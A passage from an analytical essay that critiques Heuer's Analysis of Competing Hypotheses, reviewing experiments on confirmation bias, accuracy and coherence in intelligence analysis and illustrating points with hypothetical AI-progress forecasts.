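For the third premise, Heuer relies mainly on an experiment by the British psychologist Peter Wason. Wason gave 29 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind it. They could propose as many sequences as they liked, and he told them whether each one fitted. The rule was any three ascending numbers. Most people guessed something narrower, such as ascending even numbers, and tested it with sequences that fitted their guess, such as 8-10-14. Only six gave the correct rule on their first try. When other researchers repeated the experiment, none of their 51 participants did.

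The experiment is about how people choose tests, not how they weigh evidence they already have. It also does not show that tests that fit a guess are always bad. If the true rule had been that each number is two more than the one before, 8-10-14 would have failed and refuted the guess about even numbers. The participants' tests were weak because the sequences fit both the guess and the true rule. They needed a sequence that fit only one of them, such as 3-5-9.

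Dhami and colleagues list several habits called confirmation bias. People fail to consider alternatives, look for supporting evidence instead of contrary evidence, draw conclusions from the support they find, and adjust too little when someone discredits that support. Counting only the evidence against a hypothesis addresses the habit of drawing conclusions from support. Other parts of ACH address the rest, such as listing all the hypotheses first and checking at step 6 what would follow if a key piece of evidence were wrong. An analyst could therefore accept everything Heuer says about bias and keep most of his procedure without using his scoring rule.

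### Favourable evidence that the rivals made improbable

The three premises do not imply that analysts should rank hypotheses by the evidence against them, because some favourable evidence is as informative as any contrary evidence. In one hypothetical laboratory, progress speeds up sharply in a year when the laboratory gains no new chips. In another, AI agents take over most of the research, yet progress still only keeps pace with the supply of chips. The likelihoods below are invented.

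| Event | Likelihood under takeoff | Likelihood under compute-bound growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progress without new chips | 60% | 6% | 10 to 1 for takeoff |
| AI does the research, progress follows the chips | 5% | 50% | 10 to 1 against takeoff |

The two events cancel out. A forecaster who began with even odds between takeoff and compute-bound growth should end with even odds.

An analyst can reach the same result with ACH by marking an item as inconsistent with any hypothesis that makes it improbable. Compute-bound growth then gets -2 for the first event, takeoff gets -2 for the second, and they tie. This records evidence for one hypothesis as evidence against its rivals, so the minuses alone capture much of the information the pluses would have added.

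Problems arise when analysts use "inconsistent" only for evidence that a hypothesis can hardly allow. A clever idea can speed up a laboratory without new chips, so an analyst might give compute-bound growth a 0 for the first event while still giving takeoff -2 for the second. Compute-bound growth would then score better, even though the evidence favours neither hypothesis. ACH doesn't define "inconsistent", so both analysts could say they had followed the method.

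Counting only minuses also favours vague hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis gives an 80 per cent chance to the outcome that occurs, while another spreads its probability evenly over ten outcomes and so gives it 10 per cent. The outcome favours the sharper hypothesis by 8 to 1, but an analyst might reasonably judge it consistent with both, and then the two would tie. The hypothesis that AI will keep improving at some pace would collect very few minuses, since almost nothing is improbable under it.

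### Splitting and merging the evidence

Nicholaos Jones, a philosopher at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, made a different criticism of ACH in *Critical Epistemology for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (2018). He compared it with strict falsification, Bayesian reasoning and inference to the best explanation by asking whether each method separates the hypotheses, is simple to use and limits the analyst's own biases. He found that ACH did about as well as the others. He left out whether each method tends to rank true hypotheses higher, because that is hard to determine.

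Jones then asked whether ACH is stable, meaning that the same evidence always produces the same ranking. If every hypothesis fits all the evidence, the analyst needs more evidence. If exactly one does, the answer is already clear and the later steps are unnecessary. The analysis is difficult when every hypothesis has some evidence against it, which is usually the case in forecasting.

The result then depends on what "inconsistent" means. If it means a logical contradiction, every hypothesis on the list is false and ACH cannot show which is more probable. If it means something like "implausible given the hypothesis", the ranking can depend on how the analyst divides up the evidence. Suppose takeoff has one minus, because AI has had little effect on the economy, and a plateau has two, for new records in mathematics and in coding, so takeoff ranks higher. If another analyst splits the economic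 item into output, employment and productivity, takeoff has three minuses and ranks below the plateau, although no fact has changed.

Jones considered two repairs. The first was to prefer general items to specific ones, which he rejected as too strong, ad hoc and unnecessary. The second was to weight items by diagnosticity, but the analyst would also have to choose the weights arbitrarily. He concluded that the problem has no adequate solution within ACH and that good results depend on the analyst's skill, luck or intuition.

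Practitioners can answer that a colleague can see the split rows and object to them. This is a fair defence of ACH as a record of someone's reasoning, but a weaker defence of the score, which is supposed to inform the analyst. Likelihoods avoid the problem in principle, as long as the analyst judges each new row in light of the rows above it.

### Choosing the best explanation instead

Niemoczynski wants to replace the counting of minuses. He argues that, for Popper, a theory that survives a test has only avoided refutation so far and has not been shown to be probable. ACH, however, treats the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most likely. Niemoczynski calls this an argument from ignorance, since a hypothesis may have little evidence against it simply because nobody has tested it properly.

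The objection is correct about Popper and about hypotheses that nobody has tested, but eliminating rivals can support the hypothesis that remains. If the list is complete and its hypotheses are mutually exclusive, ruling out all but one proves the remaining one. If the evidence only makes the others less probable, the remaining one becomes more probable. The inference is weak when the true hypothesis may be missing from the list or when the analyst has tested some hypotheses harder than others, and both problems are likely in forecasts about AI.

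Niemoczynski instead proposes abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation, an idea he takes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In Peirce's example, someone finds a bag of white beans and some loose white beans nearby. The best explanation is that the loose beans came from the bag, although nothing proves it. In Niemoczynski's Abductive Hypothesis Matrix, analysts rate how well each hypothesis explains each item of evidence, from 1 (very weakly) to 5 (very strongly), and choose the hypothesis with the highest total.

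He compares the two methods on an invented case in which India may be testing nuclear weapons. Instruments pick up seismic signals that could come from an underground test, but no radioactive isotopes. Satellites show more construction at known test sites, and human sources report covert activity. The region also has a history of seismic events, and geologists say the signals are ambiguous.

| Hypothesis | Total fit in Niemoczynski's matrix | Contrary items under ACH |
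|---|---|---|
| India is not testing | 11 | 3 |
| India is testing in secret | 20 | 3 |
| The signals are natural | 15 | 2 |

ACH selects natural activity, while Niemoczynski's matrix selects secret testing, which he thinks best explains the evidence as a whole. He argues that the construction and the covert activity should change how an analyst reads the ambiguous signals, and that an analyst who marks each item separately as "for" or "against" will miss this.

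The case is invented, so there is no true answer to show which method got it right. The hypotheses also overlap, since natural signals would give no reason to think India is testing. Heuer lets analysts use probabilities and reconsider how much each item of evidence matters, so they do not have to choose between "for" and "against".

The abductive matrix has the same flaw as the British handbook's scores. It adds up ratings from 1 to 5, so several good fits can outweigh one nearly impossible item. The total also leaves out the prior. Secret testing explains the missing isotopes well because secrecy can explain almost any missing evidence, so an analyst who scores only the fit will tend to favour concealment. The method counts favourable evidence, as Bayes' theorem requires, but its ratings for that evidence are no more precisely defined than ACH's minuses.

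### A corrective that may overshoot

The best defence of Heuer's rule treats it as a correction for bias rather than a theory of evidence. If people habitually give favourable evidence too much weight, a rule that gives it none may bring them closer to the truth, even though the rule would be wrong for someone without the habit. Heuer's wording supports this reading. He writes that people give more weight to evidence for a hypothesis than to evidence against it, and that "we should do just the opposite". In 2010, when members of an association of intelligence educators suggested testing ACH experimentally, he replied that common sense was enough to show that assessing inconsistent evidence would generally improve analysis.

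Whether ignoring favourable evidence helps an analyst who overweights it depends on how much they overweight it. Suppose the favourable evidence for a hypothesis is worth four doublings of its odds and the contrary evidence is worth three halvings. From even odds, the right answer is 2 to 1 in favour. An analyst who gives the favourable evidence one and a half times its proper weight gets six doublings and three halvings, or 8 to 1 in favour. An analyst who ignores the favourable evidence gets 8 to 1 against, which is further from the right answer and on the wrong side of even odds.

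Ignoring favourable evidence does less harm than overweighting it only if analysts would otherwise give it more than twice the weight it deserves. This assumes that they weigh contrary evidence correctly. If they underweight it, as Heuer thought they did, the threshold is lower. His argument does not show that the bias is large enough to justify ignoring favourable evidence.

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018) that techniques such as ACH treat biases as if they ran in only one direction. A technique designed to reduce overconfidence may produce underconfidence, and vice versa. Since the agencies did not measure how biased their analysts were to begin with, they could not tell whether a technique had corrected an error or overcorrected it. Mandel and Tetlock also worry that broad warnings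 against confirmation bias may lead analysts to second-guess themselves endlessly.

Analysts may start out either overconfident or underconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, describes a disagreement about this among scholars of national security. Political psychologists often say that officials are overconfident, which might lead them into military disasters, while others say that professional cultures that discourage analytic risks make officials underconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014) found that strategic forecasts by intelligence analysts were underconfident. Heuer expected ACH to make its users less sure of their conclusions, which would make analysts like these even more underconfident.

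## Experiments on confirmation bias

Heuer's rule of counting only the evidence against a hypothesis makes sense if analysts give far too much weight to evidence for the hypothesis they favour. Since 2004, researchers have run a handful of experiments on how strong this bias is and whether ACH weakens it. Most are small, and their definitions of confirmation bias vary.

### Measuring the bias

To test whether people interpret evidence to suit their existing beliefs, experimenters usually start by giving participants evidence that favours one hypothesis. Participants say how likely they think each hypothesis is, then read more evidence and rate how strongly each new item counts for or against each hypothesis. If those who lean towards a hypothesis also rate the new items as more favourable to it, their initial belief has probably influenced how they interpreted the new evidence.

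Suppose half of a group of forecasters reads four reports pointing to an AI takeoff, and the other half reads four pointing to a plateau. Everyone then learns that a new model has solved a hard mathematical problem at enormous cost. If the first half rates this +2 for takeoff and the second half rates it 0, the gap comes from the earlier reports, since both halves rated the same new item.

Such a gap can arise through distortion or weighting. In distortion, someone reads evidence against their favourite hypothesis as supporting it. In weighting, they correctly see which hypothesis the evidence supports, but give it +2 if that is their favourite and only +1 if it is a rival.

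Choosing which evidence to look for is separate from interpreting it, and someone could search one-sidedly but still interpret the results fairly. Wason's participants, who had to find the rule behind 2-4-6, chose poor tests but never had to interpret an ambiguous result. The ACH matrix is mainly for assessing evidence already gathered, so its effect, if any, should be mainly on interpretation.

### The MITRE experiment

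*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports the first experiment on whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. Most of the team worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and they republished the study in 2008 with Paul Lehner as lead author. The 24 participants were employees of a large research and development corporation. Twelve had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of nine and a half years.

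Participants had to explain the April 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. There were three possible causes. A crewman might have rammed the powder bags into the gun too hard, friction might have produced a spark, or the gun captain might have planted an incendiary device. Nobody has settled which is right. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15, and after each round they divided 100 points among the three causes.

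The researchers chose the items so that the first two rounds favoured ramming and sabotage and contained no evidence against any cause. The last two rounds introduced contrary evidence, mostly against ramming and sabotage, so by the end the researchers judged that friction had the least evidence against it.

Twelve randomly chosen participants took a tutorial in ACH and then rated each item from -2 to +2 against all three causes as they read it. The other twelve read the evidence and divided their points without the matrix, which they filled in only at the end.

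The researchers measured bias as the correlation between the points people gave a cause after one round and their ratings of the next round's evidence for that cause. A correlation of 0 would mean that beliefs did not predict the ratings, and 1 that they predicted them perfectly. The number of people in each group is in brackets.

| Participants | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.282 (12) | 0.359 (12) |
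| No experience as an analyst | 0.193 (7) | 0.774 (5) |
| Experience as an analyst | 0.303 (5) | 0.176 (7) |

Participants' beliefs affected their ratings, almost entirely by changing how much weight they gave the evidence. They rated an item in the opposite direction from the researchers in only 14 of a possible 984 cases. ACH made no significant difference to this bias across all participants, but it seemed to reduce it greatly among those with no experience as analysts. These novices' beliefs accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in their ratings without ACH and about 4 per cent with it. Among the experienced analysts, ACH users were slightly more biased than the others, though the difference could easily be chance.

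ACH also changed how people handled neutral evidence. Participants in both groups sometimes rated an item as evidence for or against a cause when the researchers judged it irrelevant to that cause. In the last three rounds, 61 of the 78 such ratings in the comparison group were positive, compared with 53 of 101 among the ACH users. The tilt toward positive ratings looks like a general habit of reading evidence as support. It was not confirmation bias, because it was unrelated to what participants already believed. A tutorial that stresses contrary evidence could plausibly correct such a habit.

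The result for novices is the best evidence that ACH reduces confirmation bias, but it is fragile. The researchers had not planned to compare novices with analysts, and the comparison rests on seven people against five. Each person also supplied nine pairs of beliefs and ratings, which the researchers treated as if they came from different people. On that basis, the gap between 0.193 and 0.774 is 4.15 standard errors. The right figure is somewhere between that and about one standard error, which is what the gap would be if a person's nine pairs gave no more information than a single pair. A gap of one standard error is well within the range of chance.

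The timing of the ratings is another difficulty. ACH users rated each item when they read it, but the comparison group rated all 60 after reaching a final view, and their ratings may have drifted towards it. Cheikes and colleagues found no such drift among the experienced analysts. They did not check the novices, the group that mattered, because the check would not have worked in a group where ACH seemed to reduce the bias.

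A correlation between belief and later ratings may not always reflect bias. Sixteen of the 24 participants had studied mathematics, physics, computing or engineering. An engineer who knows a lot about static electricity might find the friction theory plausible from the start and have good reasons to rate the later evidence about sparks highly.

ACH did little to change people's first conclusions. Average points for friction rose from 22.9 to 31.6 among ACH users and fell from 30.2 to 28.5 in the comparison group, but the difference was not significant, and both groups still ranked ramming first at the end. This is weak evidence against ACH, because friction was the best answer only according to the researchers' ratings, and participants often disagreed with those ratings.

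### Groups that agree and groups that don't

Convertino, Billman and colleagues (2008), in *The CACHE Study*, used the same explosion to test how the make-up of a group affects bias. They recruited 27 people, mostly university students with no background in intelligence, and led each of them to prefer one of the three causes at the start. Nine people worked alone, nine worked in groups of three whose members preferred the same cause, and nine worked in groups of three whose members each preferred a different cause.

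Everyone recorded evidence in an ACH matrix on a computer, and people in groups could chat and see one another's matrices. When the evidence was balanced, the mixed groups and the people working alone moved far from their first preferences. Members of the like-minded groups became more attached to theirs.

All 27 participants used the matrix, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. The people working alone may have changed their minds because of the matrix or because they read balanced evidence. There were also only three groups of each kind, and one stubborn member could sway a group. Still, the matrix evidently did not prevent confirmation bias among people who started out agreeing. A team of forecasters who all expect a takeoff could fill in every cell and end up more confident than before. Heuer advised involving colleagues with different perspectives when thinking up hypotheses,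 and doing so seems to matter for weighing evidence too.

Convertino and colleagues wrote in their review of earlier work that intelligence analysts in the MITRE study were less biased when they used ACH. But only the participants who had never been analysts seemed to benefit, so this summary makes the case for ACH look stronger than it is.

### A game and a disguised Iraq case

*A game-based experimental protocol for identifying and overcoming judgment biases* (Kretz, Simpson and Graham, 2012) describes a game for testing remedies for bias and reports a pilot. Players had to work out who was behind a series of insurgent attacks and why, and some of them showed confirmation bias or clung to their first guess. The pilot tested whether the game worked as an experiment, so it is not evidence for or against ACH.

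Martha Whitesmith, a researcher at King's College London, tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to Britain's intelligence agencies. She ran the experiment in 2016 and described it in an article and later a book chapter, *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020). Participants analysed a disguised version of the intelligence on Saddam Hussein's biological and nuclear weapons that the United States had used to justify invading Iraq in 2003. The task was more realistic than most because the original analysts had made errors with the same material.

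Whitesmith looked for confirmation bias and for serial position effects, in which people give more weight to information because it came first or last. ACH had no significant effect on how many participants showed either. The possibility that someone was lying had the most influence on participants' judgements of whether information was credible.

Whitesmith's experiment found no significant effect, but it would probably have missed a modest improvement. By her own calculation, it had a 78 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between the groups, which psychologists call large, but only a 45 per cent chance of detecting a medium difference of 0.5 and a 23 per cent chance of detecting a small one of 0.3.

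Whitesmith also thinks that what the MITRE team called confirmation bias was mostly a serial position effect, with people giving extra weight to what they had read first. The two effects are hard to separate when the experimenters create the initial belief by presenting the evidence for it first. A cleaner test would measure participants' beliefs before the experiment and vary the order of the evidence.

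### Choosing which evidence to look for

Enide Maegherman and three co-authors tested ACH on legal decisions in an experiment first published in 2020. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*. In the experiment, 191 law students read about a suspect who might be guilty of an offence. They could then choose questions to ask, some likely to incriminate the suspect further and others likely to clear them. One group had learned ACH, and the comparison group had read about cognitive bias.

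Students in both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate them, and rated the exonerating evidence as more important. The groups did not differ in how guilty they thought the suspect was, before or after the questions.

This is the largest experiment on ACH and bias, but it had little chance of showing a benefit. The comparison group showed no bias towards guilt, so there was nothing for ACH to correct. Its members had also read about cognitive bias beforehand, so the study compared ACH with a warning about bias rather than with ordinary judgement. Only about a third of the students who had learned ACH said they used the matrix. On average they rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100.

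Some professionals also ignore their training. In an experiment with 50 intelligence analysts, Dhami et al. (2019) found that those trained in ACH did not follow all its steps, while most untrained analysts drew up a matrix of their own accord. When the two groups work in such similar ways, we can learn little about the method from a small difference in their results.

### Which part of the procedure helps

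None of these experiments tested the first step of ACH, listing rival hypotheses, because the researchers always supplied them. In Convertino's program, participants could not change them. But this step may be the most useful part of ACH. Dhami and colleagues cite research on criminal investigations in which people who actively considered alternative scenarios were less biased. They also cite a 1984 study in which asking people to consider the opposite made them less inclined to discount conflicting evidence. Both remedies are simpler than ACH and need no matrix.

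The novices in the MITRE study most likely improved because they rated each item of evidence against every hypothesis. But the ACH users had also taken a tutorial that stressed contrary evidence, and the study's design can't separate the two effects. Counting minuses probably didn't contribute, since the bias appeared in the ratings themselves, before anyone had added them up, and the tutorial gave no instructions for combining the ratings into a conclusion.

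The 2024 study by Dhami and colleagues tested the layout of the matrix on its own. They gave 161 staff and students at a British university problems with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, and told them whether each item was consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. Some participants saw this information in the usual ACH table, with hypotheses in columns. Others saw a table with hypotheses in rows, and the rest read a paragraph about each hypothesis.

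In one problem, people who counted only the consistent evidence would choose hypothesis A, while those who considered inconsistent evidence would choose B. Overall, 56.5 per cent chose A. Most people who saw hypotheses in rows chose B, but most who saw the ACH table or the paragraphs chose A. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to read all the evidence on one hypothesis from left to right, as they read text.

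This doesn't contradict Heuer's advice to rate the evidence one item at a time. The participants' matrix already had the ratings filled in, so they were doing what an analyst does at step 5, going through all the evidence on one hypothesis. The results suggest that an analyst could fill in the matrix in its usual form and then swap its rows and columns to read it. But they come from a single problem and a sample that was 90 per cent female and about 20 years old on average.

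Choosing A is also an odd measure of confirmation bias, because participants had no favourite at the start. Those who counted only pluses were adding up the evidence wrongly, not defending a belief. ACH has the opposite flaw, since it counts only minuses.

### How biased analysts are

Heuer assumed that analysts share the biases that psychologists find in everyone else. The experiments on this disagree, partly because they measure different things.

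An experiment by Martin Tolcott and colleagues in 1989 supports him. Cheikes and colleagues describe how pairs of US Army intelligence analysts estimated which of three routes an enemy would take to attack. The pairs then received 45 reports in three rounds. Some of the reports supported the two most likely routes equally, and the rest were neutral. This evidence should have left the analysts about as confident as before, but their confidence tended to rise whichever route they had chosen. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their choice, but they gave such reports less weight and sometimes dismissed them as enemy deception.

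In the MITRE study, the experienced analysts were about half as biased as the novices, with a correlation of 0.234 compared with 0.468. ACH may not have helped the experienced analysts because their ratings depended only weakly on their beliefs to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

The second experiment by Dhami and colleagues in 2024 found little bias in 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. From their choices on two problems, the researchers inferred that 41 weighed evidence both for and against a hypothesis, 12 counted only the evidence for it and 9 counted only the evidence against it. Those who weighed both were the most sensitive to credibility. Almost all of them changed their answer when the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, compared with only three of the nine who counted only the evidence against. Nine people are too few for this to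 be more than a hint, but ACH tells analysts to count only the evidence against.

Most of the Dutch participants could combine evidence sensibly once someone else had interpreted and rated it, but they had no early belief to protect. Tolcott's analysts had to interpret the reports themselves after committing to a route, which is closer to what a forecaster does and to where the MITRE team found the bias.

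*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compares 71 experts with 118 master's students. The experts had helped a European government assess the risks of events such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents, which is work much like that of AI forecasters. The questions asked people to choose evidence for testing a hypothesis, so they measured bias in how people search for evidence, not in how they interpret it. Scores ranged from 0 (no biased answers) to 1 (all answers biased). The analysts' average was above 0.35 in every test and the students' above 0.45. The analysts did better than the students even on questions unrelated to national risk, which the researchers had not expected.

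Because nobody can score below zero on this scale, a few careless answers would be enough to make a group look biased. The gap between analysts and students is more informative, but it does not show that working as an analyst makes people less biased, since governments may pick people who already reason well.

Both groups also thought themselves less biased than the average person, and people's views of their own bias were unrelated to how biased they were. This makes it hard for analysts to judge for themselves whether they need a method like ACH. Dhami and colleagues cite a survey in which 113 British analysts reported using careful strategies at least as often as quick intuitive ones at every stage of their work. The finding weakens that survey too, because people who can't see their own bias are unlikely to report it.

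In another chapter of her book, *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, Whitesmith pooled earlier experiments and found no compelling evidence that confirmation bias or serial position effects work differently in intelligence problems than in other kinds. The amount of information and whether people had to rely on memory seemed to matter more. A written matrix reduces reliance on memory, as do ordinary notes.

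### How large the effect is

Across all 24 people in the MITRE study, ACH lowered the correlation between belief and later ratings from 0.36 to 0.28. A rough 95 per cent interval for the change, calculated in the same way as the study's tests, runs from a rise of about 0.2 to a fall of about 0.3. The true interval is wider, because each person supplied nine pairs and the calculation treats them as independent. Whitesmith's result makes a large benefit unlikely, at least for the British version of the method, and ACH helped the law students no more than a warning about bias did.

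For comparison, Heerma van Voss and colleagues gave analysts and students about 40 minutes of training, with a short lecture and a group exercise based on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Bias fell significantly in both groups. But everyone took the training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the test. The researchers also measured how participants chose evidence, not how they interpreted it. Nobody seems to have compared such a lesson directly with ACH on the same people and the same task.

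None of the experiments measured by what factor people overweight favourable evidence, which we would need to know to tell whether ignoring it does more good than harm. The best estimate of ACH's effect on confirmation bias is close to zero for experienced analysts, though a modest effect in either direction is still possible. For novices, the MITRE figures suggest a large reduction, but they come from twelve people and no later experiment has confirmed them.

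## Experiments on accuracy and coherence

An analyst can avoid confirmation bias and still get the answer wrong, so the experiments on bias do not show whether ACH is worth using. Three later experiments compared people's probabilities with those that Bayes' theorem gives for the same evidence. They also tested coherence, or agreement with the rules of probability. For example, if exactly one of takeoff, compute-bound growth and a plateau must happen, a forecaster who gives them 50, 50 and 30 per cent is incoherent because the probabilities add up to 130 per cent. We can see this before we know which one will happen.

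### An early result in favour of ACH

*Intelligence analysis in theater joint intelligence centers* (Folker, 2000) compared ACH with less formal methods. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, Folker found that ACH had significant advantages and concluded that intelligence analysis in general would benefit from more structure.

That is a lot to conclude from a test of one method. The Joint Military Intelligence College published the work in its own series of occasional papers, and Dhami and colleagues leave it out of their survey of earlier experiments. In 2014 Wheaton reported the opposite result, that people who did not use ACH gave the most accurate answers, but with too little detail to interpret it confidently. Both results are weak evidence about whether ACH improves accuracy.

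### Four tribes and twelve clues

The experiment with the fullest published record involved 50 analysts on a training course at a British intelligence organisation. They averaged 28 years of age and 14 months of experience as analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, attended a half-day class in ACH and then had to use it on a test problem. The others could tackle the problem however they liked and took the class afterwards. Dhami and colleagues studied the analysts' written workings, and Mandel and colleagues studied the probabilities they gave.

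The problem was the tribes puzzle from earlier, in which the Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo make up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. The captured man has taken a truth serum, so the analysts can trust his answers. The table gives the percentage of each tribe with each trait.

| Trait | Does the man have it? | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | Yes | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
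| Uses social media | Yes | 75 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Speaks Zebin | Yes | 50 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Employed | Yes | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Practises a religion | No | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| From a large family | No | 25 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| Educated to age 16 | No | 50 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| High socio-economic status | No | 75 | 75 | 90 | 90 |
| Speaks Zimban | Yes | 75 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| Has a political affiliation | No | 75 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
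| Wears traditional clothing | Yes | 75 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Has fair skin | No | 25 | 50 | 40 | 60 |

For each tribe, we subtract from 100 the percentages for traits that the man lacks, then multiply all twelve percentages together. This gives the chance that a tribe member would match him on every trait, which is about 9.3 in a million for the Acanda, 4.1 for the Bango, 8.5 for the Conda and 3.8 for the Dengo. Multiplying these figures by the population shares gives 0.46, 0.82, 2.56 and 1.71, which add up to about 5.56. Dividing each by that total gives the probabilities reported earlier, 46 per cent for the Conda, 31 for the Dengo, 15 for the Bango and 8 for the Acanda. We assume here that the traits are independent. The puzzle doesn't include this assumption, but Dhami and colleagues saw no sign that any analyst had assumed otherwise.

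### What the analysts did with them

Nine of the 25 ACH users correctly chose the Conda as the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 other analysts who gave an answer. The two groups gave 17 correct answers in total, and guessing would have produced about 12. With groups this small, the true effect of ACH could be anywhere from about 24 percentage points worse to 29 points better, so the result rules out a dramatic improvement but little else.

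The written workings show more. Some of the comparison group wrote too little to classify, so the totals vary.

| What the analyst did | ACH users | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Ranked all four tribes correctly | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |
| Gave two or more tribes the same rank | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
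| Considered how diagnostic the clues were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on key items | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Scored the clues consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own workings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH users did several things Heuer wanted. They were more likely to consider diagnosticity and to check what would happen if a key item were wrong. Also, 23 of them listed all twelve clues, compared with 17 in the other group.

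But only three of them used the population shares. Without the shares, the Acanda, the least probable tribe, looks the most likely even if the rest of the calculation is correct. The comparison group used the shares much more often but made other mistakes. Eight of its members added the percentages, or did something similar, instead of multiplying them. Adding gives the Acanda and the Conda equal totals on this puzzle.

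Only five ACH users followed the rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence. Nineteen counted evidence on both sides, and one counted only the consistent evidence. So the experiment tested ACH as recently trained analysts use it, which differs from Heuer's version. Following the rule would probably not have helped, since all four tribes tie under the simple inconsistency scoring described earlier.

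We should expect ties and inconsistent scoring when ACH reduces percentages to five marks without defining them. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more heavily against hypothesis B, but disagree about where "highly inconsistent" (-2) begins. All of them score A at -5. The first gives -2 to all three items against B, so B scores -6 and A wins. The second gives -2 to two of them and -1 to the third, so the hypotheses tie. The third reserves -2 for extreme cases and gives each item -1, so B scores -3 and wins.

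Across both groups, four of the five analysts whose clue scores were consistent chose the Conda, compared with nine of the other 29. Five people is too few to rely on, but the pattern makes sense.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to ACH. The comparison group was asked to consider how likely all the hypotheses were, name the most diagnostic information and explain why they had rejected the alternatives, which is much of Heuer's advice without the matrix. The ACH users also had only half a day's training, and people with more practice might do better.

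### Probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent

After solving the problem, the analysts gave a probability for each tribe. They also gave the probability that the man was hostile (Acanda or Conda) and the probability that he was friendly (Bango or Dengo). The four tribe probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but on average they added up to 177 per cent among the ACH users and 154 per cent in the comparison group. The probabilities for "hostile" and "friendly" came much closer to 100, with totals of 95 and 98 per cent.

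Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. When people judge the parts of a possibility separately, they give them more probability in total than they give the whole. ACH users showed the effect slightly more strongly, which fits the procedure, since they consider each hypothesis in its own column and never have to divide 100 per cent among the hypotheses.

ACH users' probabilities were also further from the correct ones. Their average error was 26 percentage points per tribe, compared with 21 points in the other group and 33 points for random numbers. Karvetski and Mandel later described the ACH users as less coherent and marginally less accurate. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the differences in the totals and in the errors both went against ACH but neither was statistically significant.

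ACH users did clearly better on one measure, judging how useful each clue was. The analysts rated the clues, and the researchers compared these ratings with how much each clue really improved the chance of choosing the right tribe. The average correlation was 0.68 for ACH users and 0.17 for the others. Working along the rows seems to teach people which evidence matters. However, the people who judged the clues best were noticeably more accurate about the tribes only in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that ACH directs attention to each item of evidence but gives people a poor rule for combining the items. They had not predicted this result, and nobody seems to have repeated the test.

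### Correcting and averaging the answers

The researchers then tried to improve the answers the analysts had already given. They first adjusted the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, which they call coherentisation. If someone gives the four tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total is 120. Taking 5 points off each gives 15, 25, 35 and 25, the closest set of numbers that adds up to 100. Another way is to divide each number by 1.2, which gives about 17, 25, 33 and 25.

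The closest-set correction cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and division would have cut it to 13. After correction the ACH users were almost as accurate as the others, so most of the gap had come from totals that were too high. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points. Groups of two did significantly better than individuals, and groups of three better than groups of two, but no single addition after that brought a significant gain. Giving more weight to the more coherent analysts did not help.

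These gains look smaller when compared with two simple answers. Giving each tribe 25 per cent would have produced an average error of about 13 points, and copying the population shares would have produced an error of about 10 points. Even after correction and averaging, the estimates of fifty analysts with twelve clues were barely more accurate than the population shares. The shares alone would have pointed to the wrong tribe, though, since the Dengo are the largest.

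Averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, because it pushes any set of answers towards 25 per cent each, and the right answers to this puzzle are not far from that. If the clues had made the Conda 97 per cent likely and the others 1 per cent each, answering 25 per cent for every tribe would have been wrong by 36 points on average. The ranking of the tribes is better evidence that the analysts knew something, because averaging brought their ranking closer to the right one but did not do so for random answers.

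Forecasts can also be recalibrated using a track record, but only when the forecasters' past errors are known. Mandel and Barnes found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and that moving them closer to 0 or 100 per cent removed much of the underconfidence. Stastny and Lehner (2018) reported that a classified prediction market, in which analysts saw one another's pooled forecasts, was substantially more accurate than conventional analysis on the same questions. Mandel favours pooling, but advised some scepticism about that comparison too.

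### The same clue twice

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method that breaks Bayes' theorem into smaller steps. Participants played the role of analysts and judged three hypotheses. Neither method made them more accurate, and ACH made their probabilities less coherent. As in the tribes experiment, correcting the totals and averaging the answers produced large gains.

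In this experiment, ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as independent. The tendency became stronger when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious. Karvetski and Mandel think people saw a repeating pattern and copied their ratings from one row to the next. This would be easy in a matrix, where similar rows sit one above the other. The Bayesian method did not solve the problem either, so replacing ACH with a formula is not enough.

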